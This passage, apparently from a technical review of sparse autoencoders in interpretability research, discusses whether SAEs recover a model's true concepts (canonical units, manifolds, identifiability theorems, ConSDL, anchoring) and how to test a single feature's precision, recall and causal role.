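All of this assumes that there is one true dictionary D∗. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether SAEs can find such a dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down into smaller ones).

Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger SAE into it. Each latent adds its own term to the reconstruction, so this requires no retraining. If the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the error should fall. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs that information, the new reconstruction includes it twice. For example, if the correct contribution of "French" is f, the reconstruction now contains 2f, and the error rises.

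Leask and colleagues found latents of both kinds in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. They inserted latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768. Latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. More similar ones tended to make it worse, so they had to replace their counterparts instead of joining them. The researchers alternated between insertions and replacements until the 768-latent SAE had become one with 12,288 latents, and the reconstruction improved on average at each step.

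The new latents show that the smaller SAEs missed information, but a drop in reconstruction error doesn't show that the added latents are true concepts. The replacement latents lowered the average number of active latents. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that they combined those smaller-SAE latents.

One test of whether latents are atomic used a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", to split latents such as "Einstein" into parts. These parts often resembled latents in smaller SAEs, so the larger SAEs seem to have combined units that smaller ones keep separate.

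Leask and colleagues use a network that represents three colors and three shapes to illustrate how optimizing for sparsity can lead an SAE to combine concepts. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination of color and shape, is sparser than one with six, one for each individual color or shape, but it has no latent for "blue".

It is tempting to treat the six colors and shapes as the canonical set, but even they may not be unique. Suppose every input has exactly one color and one shape, with directions c and s. For any vector v,

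c + s = (c + v) + (s − v)

We can therefore add v to all three color directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any activation. The new dictionary also has six atoms and uses two per input. An L1 penalty might favor a particular v, but that choice would come from the penalty, not the network. The ambiguity disappears if some inputs have a color but no shape, since adding v would then change their activations.

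These experiments show that current SAEs don't find canonical units, but they don't rule out that such units exist. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, though they conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a set of units that suits every purpose.

### Concepts that form curves

There may be no unique set of directions if some concepts aren't directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. They found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, temperatures and colors. When they gradually moved activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the manifold's shape.

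In a more general model than x = D∗z∗, each active concept contributes a point on its own manifold, and the activation is the sum of these points. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the original model.

An SAE can "capture" a manifold with a small group of latents that fire together and whose atoms span the space containing it. For a circle in a plane, atoms along two axes and their opposites would be enough. An SAE can also "tile" the manifold, with different latents covering different parts. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" if the parts hardly overlap, and "dilution" if many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

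In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best at a k of about 4. A smaller k shattered them, and a larger k diluted them. SAEs of five architectures were then trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and only those with an explained variance above 0.85 were analysed. For each manifold, the most useful latents were selected one by one to measure how much of the manifold they reconstructed. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, as one would expect from dilution.

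Among the latents for years, for example, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others fired around a particular decade. These latents are easy to describe, and together they preserve much of the geometry, but no single one represents the year. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder recovers a manifold coherently.

They also suggest that manifolds can explain why training runs disagree, although they don't test this. The simplest case is a circle on which all angles are equally common. Rotating an SAE's encoder directions and atoms for the circle together by the same angle doesn't change its reconstruction error or sparsity, so the loss doesn't favor any particular rotation. Different random starts could therefore lead to different but equally good sets of latents.

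A circle alone would not explain the near-total mismatches that Paulo and Belrose observed. If an SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced atoms, any rotation leaves each atom within 45 degrees of one of the original atoms, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.71. That would narrowly pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7, whereas some of their orphans had similarities of 0.10 or 0.27. With more atoms on the circle, the minimum similarity is higher. Similarities can be lower in spaces with more dimensions. In 16 dimensions, there are two sets of perpendicular axes in which every axis of one has an absolute similarity of only 0.25 with every axis of the other. Equivalent tilings might therefore explain some orphans, but probably only for concepts that occupy many dimensions.

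If two SAEs cover the same circle with different latents, both have found the circle, and neither has truer directions than the other. A score that compares their directions one by one would not detect this agreement. Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of latents whose activity is linked, including latents that tend not to fire together. The method recovered known manifolds for temperature and color without labels, but they consider it a workaround because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups unreliable.

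### Useful without being true

An SAE is arguably worth using even if it doesn't find the true concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that its features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, and SAEs that divide the same activations differently can all be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. If a latent reliably detects legal text, a researcher can use it to find such text whether or not "legal" is a variable in the model.

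This is a reasonable defense of SAEs as tools, but it means giving up several stronger claims, the most ambitious being that SAEs could list everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose connect this hope to safety claims, such as the claim that a model will never lie. Without a complete list, failing to find a latent for deception is little evidence that the model has no concept of deception, because another run or a larger SAE might find such a latent.

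If we accept the reply, we also can't infer that the model computes with a variable just because the matching latent is interpretable. A latent can be a useful detector even if it combines several of the model's variables or covers only part of one. Showing that the model uses the latent's variable requires separate evidence, such as an experiment that changes the latent and measures the effect on the model's behavior.

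Counts and comparisons of latents can also be unreliable. Suppose someone trains an SAE on a model before and after fine-tuning and finds that 70% of the latents have no counterpart. By Paulo and Belrose's measure, two SAEs trained on the same unchanged Llama model differ by that much. Before attributing any of the difference to fine-tuning, one would have to measure how much the SAEs vary between runs on each model. This is why Song and colleagues argue that even researchers who want only a useful decomposition should report its consistency.

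## Which conditions or changes make recovery possible?

Good reconstruction implies recovery only under some conditions. Suppose the directions for "French", "legal" and "medical" don't all lie in one plane, and every text contains exactly two of the three concepts, in varying strengths. The activations of French legal texts then fill part of one plane, those of French medical texts part of another, and those of legal medical texts part of a third.

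Now suppose an SAE has three latents, at most two of them active at once, and reconstructs every activation exactly. Two atoms can span only one plane, and three atoms form only three pairs, so each pair must span a different one of the three planes. Each atom belongs to two pairs, so it lies in two of the planes. The French legal and French medical planes meet only along the French direction, and the other two pairs of planes meet only along the legal and medical directions. Every atom therefore points along a concept, so zero error implies dictionary recovery here even though no concept ever occurs alone.

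Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved a general version of this result that also covers superposition. It assumes that the SAE has as many latents as there are concepts, that each input contains at most k concepts, and that every set of 2k true directions is linearly independent. The concepts must also occur in enough different combinations, with enough inputs for each combination. Under these conditions, any dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k active latents per input is the true one, up to order and scale.

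Small changes to the example show why these conditions matter. Without French medical texts, exact reconstruction still determines the legal atom, but the French atom could point along f − t·l for any positive t, where f and l are the French and legal directions. The code (a, b + t·a) would then exactly reconstruct a text with French strength a and legal strength b. If the SAE had nine latents instead of three, it could use three rotated atoms for each plane and reconstruct everything without learning any of the concepts.

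The number of inputs matters because two French legal texts determine their plane only if the SAE uses the same pair of atoms for both. With four such texts, at least two must share a pair, since there are only three pairs. With 4,096 latents and 40 active, the same guarantee requires about 10⁹⁸ inputs for each combination of concepts. Experiments on artificial data show that far fewer are enough in practice, but no language model's training data comes close to the number required for the guarantee.

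| Condition | For the learned latents | For the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| At most k active per input | Easy to check | Unknown |
| As many latents as concepts | We choose the number of latents | Unknown |
| Varied combinations | We can count which latents fire together | We can check only concepts with labels |
| Sufficiently independent directions | We can check pairs and samples of larger sets | Unknown |
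| Enough inputs | We know how many there were | We don't know how many are needed |
| Exact reconstruction | Easy to check, and never true in practice | Does not apply |

Even when the true dictionary is the only solution, training has to find it. Nelson and colleagues cite Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), who proved that a number of inputs proportional to n log n is enough to determine n concepts in n dimensions if the codes are random and sparse. That amount of data is realistic, but the result doesn't cover superposition, which requires more concepts than dimensions. Choi and colleagues describe a result by Agarwal and colleagues (2016) that allows this. It shows that alternating between estimating the codes and updating the dictionary recovers both, given enough data and a starting dictionary close to the true one. However, we cannot check how close a starting dictionary is without already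 knowing the true one.

### When two SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues replace the restricted isometry property with a condition that covers only codes an SAE produces, so combinations of atoms that never occur in the data no longer matter. A dictionary has this approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) if, for any two inputs, it nearly preserves the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. As before, a constant δ below 1 measures how much lengths can change.

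Their main theorem concerns two SAEs with the same number of latents and the same k. It says that the dictionaries and codes must nearly match, up to order and sign, if both SAEs meet these conditions:

- The aRIP holds with δ below 1.
- For every atom, some two inputs share that atom and no other, and for every pair of atoms, some two inputs use one each and have no atoms in common.
- The codes that share a support vary in all k dimensions.
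- The values of the active latents are the best possible ones for that support.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error is below a fixed limit on every input.

The proof generalises the argument about planes. Inputs with the same support fill a k-dimensional space, and the second SAE must cover nearly the same space with k of its own atoms. If two such spaces share exactly one atom, they intersect only along that atom's direction. The corresponding spaces in the second SAE must therefore also share exactly one atom, which points in nearly the same direction.

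The aRIP excludes the rotated dictionary for "French" and "legal". A mostly French text uses the atoms (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and a mostly legal text uses (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Together the two texts use three atoms in a plane, so some combination of these atoms cancels completely and δ cannot be below 1.

The limit on the reconstruction error is much harder to meet. If ε is the largest error on any input, the theorem requires

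ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

where ζ measures how well the codes with a given support spread out over its k dimensions. For k = 40 and activations of length one, the right-hand side cannot exceed about 0.007, even with a perfect dictionary and perfectly spread codes. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to an error of length 0.38, more than 50 times the limit. Even their best SAE on artificial data exceeds it several times over. The theorem shows which properties favor agreement, but it does not cover any SAE they trained.

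The condition on how codes vary has changed since the paper was accepted. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, the researchers found that their original condition was too weak. It required k sufficiently different codes with a given support in one SAE, but the proof works only if the inputs that produce those codes also share a support in the other SAE. The corrected condition requires the codes to fill a region of positive volume.

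The theorem shows that SAEs meeting its conditions agree with each other, which doesn't rule out absorption. With k = 1, an SAE with the merged atom for "short" reconstructs both kinds of word exactly, its two atoms are linearly independent, and each latent fires alone. If activation strengths vary, this SAE meets every condition of the theorem, so any other SAE that meets them must also learn the merged atom. The true dictionary doesn't meet the conditions, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so no two inputs share only the "short" atom.

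The theorem could apply to recovery if we replaced the second SAE with the true dictionary and codes, since the proof doesn't depend on how the second dictionary was obtained. But the true concepts would then have to meet all the theorem's conditions. For the SAEs on Pythia-160M, there would have to be exactly 4,096 concepts with 40 active on every input, and nobody can check this. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim that SAEs with the aRIP recover the process that generated the data.

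### Better reconstruction with less stable codes

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the k largest values regardless of sign, so one latent can do the work of two opposite atoms. The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a training penalty for atoms that violate the aRIP. The multistep version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoder pass with five steps of the form

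z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

where S is a learned matrix that lets active latents correct one another, much as ISTA does.

They trained each SAE several times and measured how much the supports (the sets of active latents) overlapped between runs. After matching the atoms between two runs, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one. The artificial data had 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions, with 40 active on each input. The concept directions were either independent or clustered, and clustering made some of them similar.

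| SAE | Independent directions: error, overlap | Clustered directions: error, overlap | Pythia-160M: error, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447, 0.113 | 0.357, 0.149 | 0.166, 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318, 0.487 | 0.303, 0.393 | 0.177, 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318, 0.487 | 0.319, 0.497 | 0.179, 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001, 0.997 | 0.040, 0.873 | 0.148, 0.375 |

When the directions are independent, the multistep encoder nearly eliminates the reconstruction error and the disagreement between runs. Most of the earlier error came from the ordinary encoder. Keeping the iSAE dictionaries but computing the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.913. The large gain from TopK to AbsTopK is weaker evidence about real models, because the artificial concepts take negative values about half the time and a TopK latent cannot represent negative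 values.

On Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder again gives the lowest error, but its codes are now the least stable. Its overlap of 0.375 means roughly 22 of the 40 active latents match between runs, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK. On the image model DINOv2, the lower a design's error, the lower its overlap. If we had chosen among these four designs by reconstruction, we would have picked the least consistent one on both real models and the most consistent one on both kinds of artificial data.

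Reconstruction works as a guide in the artificial data because every activation is a sum of 40 out of 4,096 directions, so there is an exact solution and a lower error usually means being closer to it. It may fail as a guide on real activations because they have no such solution. A more flexible encoder could then find many different dictionaries that all reconstruct slightly better than an ordinary encoder can. Nelson and colleagues instead suspect an optimisation problem, since the new encoder can reconstruct well but training doesn't settle on the same solution each time. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

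The results for the aRIP penalty are also mixed. On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the overlap of the codes from orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472, as the theory would suggest, but lowered the overlap of the encoder's own codes from 0.631 to 0.526. On SAEBench, all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing, so a researcher relying on that score would have missed the differences in stability.

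### Sparse coding throughout training

Choi and colleagues drop the encoder altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats four steps for each batch of activations:

1. With the dictionary fixed, FISTA finds non-negative codes that minimise half the squared error plus an L1 penalty. The researchers use 30 iterations per input on real models.
2. The method keeps each code's support and refits the values without the penalty. If an activation equals a single atom, for example, the L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks its latent from 1 to 1 − λ, and refitting restores it to 1.
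3. For each active atom, the method finds the most similar atom that is active on the same input. If their cosine similarity exceeds a margin, the loss includes a penalty that pushes them apart.
4. With the codes fixed, a gradient step improves the dictionary, and the method rescales every atom to length one.

ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly on all 16 kinds of artificial data used to compare agreement with recovery. Ordinary SAEs did well only in the easier settings. In the hardest setting, with 12,288 concepts and the most unequal frequencies, the TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with the true directions, and its codes had an MCC of 0.14.

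This is strong evidence that the ordinary SAEs' failures in these settings were avoidable. The same activations contained enough information to find the concepts, so neither superposition nor rare concepts made recovery impossible. Making concept frequencies more unequal didn't always hurt recovery. With 12,288 concepts, the TopK SAE's dictionary similarity was only 0.18 when all concepts were equally common, presumably because no concept occurred often enough to stand out.

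Per-sample sparse coding alone doesn't explain ConSDL's success. The researchers removed its other components one at a time on Pythia-160M, using 12,288 atoms and similar sparsity for each version.

| Version | R² | Atom agreement between runs | Code agreement between runs | Dead atoms | Duplicate atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0 | 3,191 |
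| With similarity penalty | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 8,652 | 239 |
| Full ConSDL | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Without refitting, most atoms in the dictionary become inactive. This may help to explain why Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classical method, which also used FISTA throughout training, failed with large dictionaries. Refitting fixes the inactive atoms but leaves about a quarter of all atoms as near-copies of others. The similarity penalty removes these near-copies, and agreement between runs falls slightly because they had inflated it. Reconstruction barely changes, from an R² of 0.92 with thousands of near-copies to 0.93 with none.

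Choi and colleagues then compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two language models and two image models, using three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL improved agreement on atoms by 17.6% and agreement on codes by 35.9% relative to the average of the six. That average includes some weak SAEs, and the gains over the strongest SAE for each measure were 1.9% and 13.3%. There was almost no gain on Pythia-160M, where code agreement was 0.77 for ConSDL and 0.76 for an ordinary ReLU SAE. On GPT-2 Small, its code agreement was 9.6% better than that of the best alternative.

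In this comparison, the iSAE, which Nelson and colleagues designed for consistency, had a code agreement of 0.43 on Pythia-160M, well below the TopK SAE's 0.69. Nelson and colleagues had found the iSAE more consistent than TopK on the same model. The two groups used different layers, training texts and measures of agreement, so we cannot tell which difference explains the conflicting results. The conflict does suggest that a gain in consistency measured in one setup may not carry over to another.

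ConSDL's reconstruction was about as good as that of the other methods, and its sparse probing scores were close to the best of theirs but rarely higher. With a dictionary of 12,288 atoms on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and about 22 times as long to compute codes after training. Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters.

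These tests also don't show how ConSDL handles absorption, because the artificial concepts occur independently. In the "short" example, ConSDL's loss is zero for both the true dictionary and the fully merged one, so training that reaches either would stay there. The similarity penalty doesn't help, because the "starts with S" latent and the merged latent never fire on the same word. It might help earlier in training, when absorption is only partial and both latents still fire on "short", by pushing the "short" atom back towards its true direction.

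The penalty could also favor an incorrect dictionary. If "French" and "Quebec" truly have similar directions and often occur together, the penalty pushes their atoms apart, and the correct dictionary has a higher loss than one with more distinct atoms. A margin limits this problem, but the right margin depends on how similar the true directions are.

ConSDL also does not show which level of detail is right. On the image model CLIP, an atom for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six atoms in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. Across the four models, 45–55% of the consistent atoms in the small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the large ones, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs. Choi and colleagues interpret this as discovering finer concepts, but it also resembles splitting. We cannot tell from agreement between runs of the same size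 whether the model represents "golden retriever", its fur and tail, or all of them.

### Fixing some of the atoms in advance

If many dictionaries fit the data equally well, knowing a few true directions could narrow the choice. Tang and colleagues call this feature anchoring. They assign some of the latents to known directions and add a penalty to the loss:

‖W₁ − Aᵀ‖² + ‖D₁ − A‖²

The columns of A are the known directions, W₁ holds the encoder weights of the anchored latents, and D₁ holds their atoms. The penalty grows as either the weights or the atoms move away from the known directions.

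With perpendicular concepts, one anchor can determine another concept. Suppose we anchor "French" perfectly in a ReLU SAE that can use at most two latents per text. On a text with French strength a and legal strength b, the anchored latent contributes a·f, where f is the French direction. The other active latent must then supply b·l, where l is the legal direction, so its atom must point along l. This argument requires anchoring the encoder as well as the atom, because otherwise the French latent could have a value other than a.

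However, anchoring the encoder causes interference when directions overlap, as in the example of two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The penalty pulls the anchored latents away from the weights that would correct the interference.

Tang and colleagues tested anchoring on the Linear Representation Bench, their benchmark with 1,000 concepts, using SAEs with 16,000 latents. They supplied a random subset of the true directions as anchors. The share of concepts recovered rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK, from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK and from 83.7% to 87.3% for Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs still recovered none. These gains are small, and at least part of them could come from the anchored concepts, since the score includes them.

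Results on CLIP look much better, but the score may overstate recovery. Nobody knows CLIP's true directions, so the researchers treated the average activation of each ImageNet class as its true direction. With 30 anchors, recovery rose from 0% to about 24% for all three kinds of SAE. The anchors covered only 3% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so most of the recovered classes had no anchor of their own. However, the score lets several classes match the same latent. If two dog breeds have similar average activations, a latent anchored to one can count as recovering both.

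It is also doubtful whether a class average is a true direction. If French texts are often legal, their average activation contains some of the legal direction too. Subtracting the average of all other texts doesn't remove the correlation. With the frequencies from the hedging example, the difference is f + 0.4·l, the same mixed atom that hedging produced. Anchoring a latent to this direction would build that error into the dictionary.

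Tang and colleagues show that training can get stuck when one latent responds to several concepts and another latent is dead. In their example, a single latent fires on two perpendicular concepts and reconstructs each as the midpoint between them. No small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone improves the reconstruction, although giving each concept its own latent would reduce the error to zero. Resampling restarts dead latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. In their experiment on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, resampling lowered the final loss, which shows that training had been stuck, but not that the restarted latents found true concepts.

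### Information from outside the activations

Labels can supply training targets as well as anchors. If we know the true values of some concepts on a set of inputs, we can train a decoder to predict them, and the objective then contains part of z∗ instead of only the activation. This worked well in the artificial networks of *Complete or Sparse*. The probes for first letters and chess positions, which also learned from labels, did better than SAE latents.

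This approach assumes that the labels match variables the network uses, and that the labelled examples separate each concept from others that usually occur with it. We can meet the second requirement by balancing the data. If legal texts are as common among the French examples as among the others, the difference between the two averages no longer contains any legal content. But we have to know which concepts to balance, and we can only label concepts we have already thought of. Labels therefore help to check whether an SAE has found a particular concept, but they can't replace SAEs for finding unexpected ones.

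Pairs of inputs require less prior knowledge. Suppose two texts differ in a single concept i. Everything they share cancels when we subtract one activation from the other:

x′ − x = D∗(z′ − z) = (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

If two inputs differ in only one concept, the difference between their activations points exactly along that concept's direction, however many other concepts are active and however often they occur together in ordinary text. Nobody has to name the concept that changed. If several concepts change at once, the difference is a sum of fewer directions than either activation, so the sparse coding problem becomes easier. The sparse shift autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues describe rely on this.

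This approach assumes that the pairs differ in only a few concepts, but translating a contract from French to English also changes its words, its length in tokens and perhaps its legal system. Even perfect pairs leave some ambiguities. In the example with colors and shapes, the same vector v could be part of every color direction. Changing a blue circle into a red circle shows only the difference between the red and blue directions, and v cancels out of that difference.

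Adding unpaired texts can also help to separate concepts. If French and legal content always occur together in a collection of texts, adding French recipes and English contracts supplies the combinations that the identifiability theorems require, provided that the network represents "French" in the same direction in the original and added texts. More text cannot help when one concept logically implies another. For example, every text that contains the word "short" also contains its first letter. Separating those two concepts requires other evidence, such as labels for the first letter or experiments on how the network uses each direction.

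## What can be read off a single feature?

Nobody can check a whole dictionary against a language model's true concepts, but we can use labelled texts to check one feature against one concept. Suppose the texts that activate a feature most strongly are all passages from contracts, statutes and court rulings, so a researcher labels it "legal text". The researcher might then make any of five claims about the feature, and each needs its own evidence.

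| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent fires on legal text | Labels for a sample of everything that activates it, including weak activations |
| It fires whenever a text is legal | Legal texts collected without using the latent |
| Its silence shows that a text is not legal | The share of legal texts it misses, and how common legal texts are |
| Its value measures how legal a text is | Legal texts whose strength varies in a known way |
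| The network uses its atom's direction for "legal" | Experiments that change the activation |

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers what occurs together, the middle rung what changes when we intervene, and the top rung what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. A list of texts that activate a latent, however long, belongs to the lowest rung, so it cannot support the last claim in the table.

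In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47–54% used wording that could suggest more than the method had established. A recurring example was the claim that a model "represents" something, based only on observing when a feature fires. Language models did most of the classification. The researchers stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

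### When the feature fires

The following numbers are invented. A researcher tests the "legal text" latent on 1,000 texts, of which 100 are legal.

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not legal | 5 | 895 | 900 |

The latent's precision, the share of its activations that are correct, is 60/65, or 92%. Its 20 strongest examples may well all be legal, because the five false alarms could be among its weakest activations, so we have to sample from the whole range of activation values to estimate precision. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, say that one known problem with SAEs is weak activations that don't seem interpretable.

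Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose only one text in 1,000 is legal, but the latent still fires on 60% of legal texts and on 5 in 900 of the others. In a million texts, it fires on 600 legal texts and 5,550 others, so its precision is only about 10%. A test set in which half the texts are legal would make the latent look far more reliable than it is on ordinary text.

Even when a latent detects something reliably, its description can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In another dataset, the latent that best identified headlines from the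 Obama years, with an AUC of 0.782, seemed to respond to strings of numbers, presumably because of some quirk of the dataset.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that we've labeled a latent correctly. The squared error depends on what the latents add up to, so it stays the same whether we call one of them "Italy" or "scientific authors".

### When the feature is silent

In the invented test, the latent fires on only 60% of the legal texts (its recall). It does not fire on 935 texts, 40 of which are legal. The absence of firing therefore lowers the probability that a text is legal modestly, from 10% to 4.3%.

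The latent fires on 60% of legal texts and 0.56% of others, so firing multiplies the odds that a text is legal by 108. It is silent on 40% of legal texts and 99.4% of others, so silence divides those odds by only 2.5. If its recall were 99%, silence would divide them by about 100. People who want to use a latent to rule something out, such as a harmful request, need silence to reduce the odds by a large factor, and they can't estimate that factor from a page of correct examples.

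The legal texts that the latent misses hardly affect its score on the usual interpretability test. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model judges 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that don't. On average, about 46 of the 50 activating texts would be legal, and about 48 of the other 50 would not be. A judge who picks the legal texts would be right 94% of the time. If the latent's recall rose from 60% to 100%, with the same five false alarms, the judge would be right 98% of the time, only four points more.

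The 40 missed texts also have little effect on reconstruction error. If the latent is silent on them because of absorption, more specific latents add the legal direction instead, and the misses may cause no error. If no latent adds it, the average squared error rises by 0.04 times the concept's squared strength. With 20 equally strong, perpendicular concepts active on each text, that is about 0.2% of their total squared strength.

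Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test for this gap. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and asked a language model to write 10 new passages like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. The language model was not given a description of the latent, so a badly worded description could not lower the score.

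They applied the test to an SAE with a million latents on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents they analysed did well, but a high interpretability score didn't guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. To check whether poor passages explained the failures, they showed people 62 passages that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with genuine examples. People rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's known examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones.

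These figures cover only a minority of latents, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly 80% of the 10,000 they sampled. The excluded latents either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, as we would expect if wider SAEs have more splitting and absorption.

High sensitivity doesn't mean that a latent covers everything its label suggests. If every known example is an English contract, the language model will write more English contracts. The test then measures recall on texts similar to those that already activate the latent, and it leaves out French contracts.

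### New kinds of input

Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of this kind, a latent that detected whether an English text contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was not active at all on the French one.

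The invented latent could have the same problem. Suppose all 60 legal texts on which it fires are in English and all 40 that it misses are in French. Its recall would be 100% on an English test set and 0% on a French one, so the 60% mostly reflects the mix of languages in the test. Researchers can look for such gaps by grouping the texts that contain the concept by other properties, such as language, topic and format, and calculating recall for each group.

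This kind of failure has several possible explanations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAEs predictably do poorly on unfamiliar data because they use one trained encoder for every input, and that encoder learns which concepts usually occur together. In their own experiments, however, bad dictionaries were the main problem. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of identifiability, meaning that the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new data. A simpler explanation for the "living room" latent is that the model may have a variable for the English phrase, separate from its variable for the room. In that case the latent is right and only its label is too broad. The translation test shows that the label is wrong but cannot distinguish between these explanations.

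Training a second SAE can help narrow down why a "legal text" latent misses some legal texts. If the matching latents in both SAEs have a recall of 60% and miss texts independently, together they should fire on 84% of legal texts, and many of the gaps come from randomness in training. If both latents miss the French texts, the cause is more systematic. It could be the loss, the training data or the model itself, and agreement between the SAEs doesn't show which.

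### What the value measures

A latent can detect a concept perfectly without measuring its strength. Suppose 10% of texts are legal, with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equally often, and a latent equals 1 on every legal text and 0 on all others. Among legal texts, the latent's value never changes, so it is unrelated to strength. Yet across all texts, the correlation between value and strength is 0.92, because both are zero on the 90% of texts that aren't legal.

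To test whether the value measures strength, we should calculate the correlation only on texts that contain the concept. We should also check whether the same value means the same strength in different contexts. This was not true of the "living room" latent, whose value depended on the language even though the meaning stayed the same.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs exactly even when a single latent's values cannot be compared across texts. Suppose the "legal text" latent has the value 1 on an English contract and 0.6 on an equally legal French one. A "French legal text" latent can supply the missing 0.4 of the legal direction, which makes the reconstruction exact for both contracts, but ranking texts by the first latent would wrongly suggest that French contracts are less legal. A better test than reconstruction is to vary how legal a text is while keeping its language and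 topic fixed, and to repeat this for several languages and topics.

### Whether the network uses the direction

For the last claim in the table, researchers usually try steering. They add a multiple of the latent's atom d to the activation x,

x + αd

and check whether the model's output becomes more legal as α increases. If it does, Joshi and colleagues say, the atom is a "control handle" for legal content. It doesn't follow that the model has an internal variable for "legal" that it normally computes along this direction. The atom may mix several concepts, or push the output towards legal wording by a route the model doesn't otherwise use.

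A large enough change in any direction will disturb a model's output, so an experiment needs controls. The simplest is to add random vectors of the same length and see whether they have a similar effect. If only the atom makes the output more legal, the effect comes from its direction, not the size of the change.

This control is easy to pass, however. Suppose the model uses a direction u for "legal", and α is small enough that the effect is proportional to the overlap with u. In Gemma-2-2B, a badly mixed atom with a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to u would still have about 30 times the effect of a typical random vector. Steering also cannot locate u very precisely, because steering 10 degrees away from u weakens the effect by only 1.5%.

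Comparing the atom with its own parts is a stricter control. Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the atom of their "short" latent, and the effect on spelling disappeared. For the legal latent, we could estimate the legal direction from labelled texts, remove it from the atom and steer with what is left. If the output still becomes more legal, the estimated direction doesn't explain the atom's effect. We should also measure unrelated properties of the output, such as its language, since a mixed atom would change those too.

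Switching a latent off instead tests whether a behavior depends on it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a component can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary, because the model may have other routes to the same result. Low recall makes such experiments harder to interpret. Setting the latent to zero to remove legal content would have no effect on the 40 legal texts where it is already inactive.

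### How features compare with simpler tools

If SAE features were the variables a model computes with, we might expect them to be good for detecting concepts in the model and steering its behavior. Researchers can test this without knowing the true concepts by comparing features with simpler methods on a practical task.

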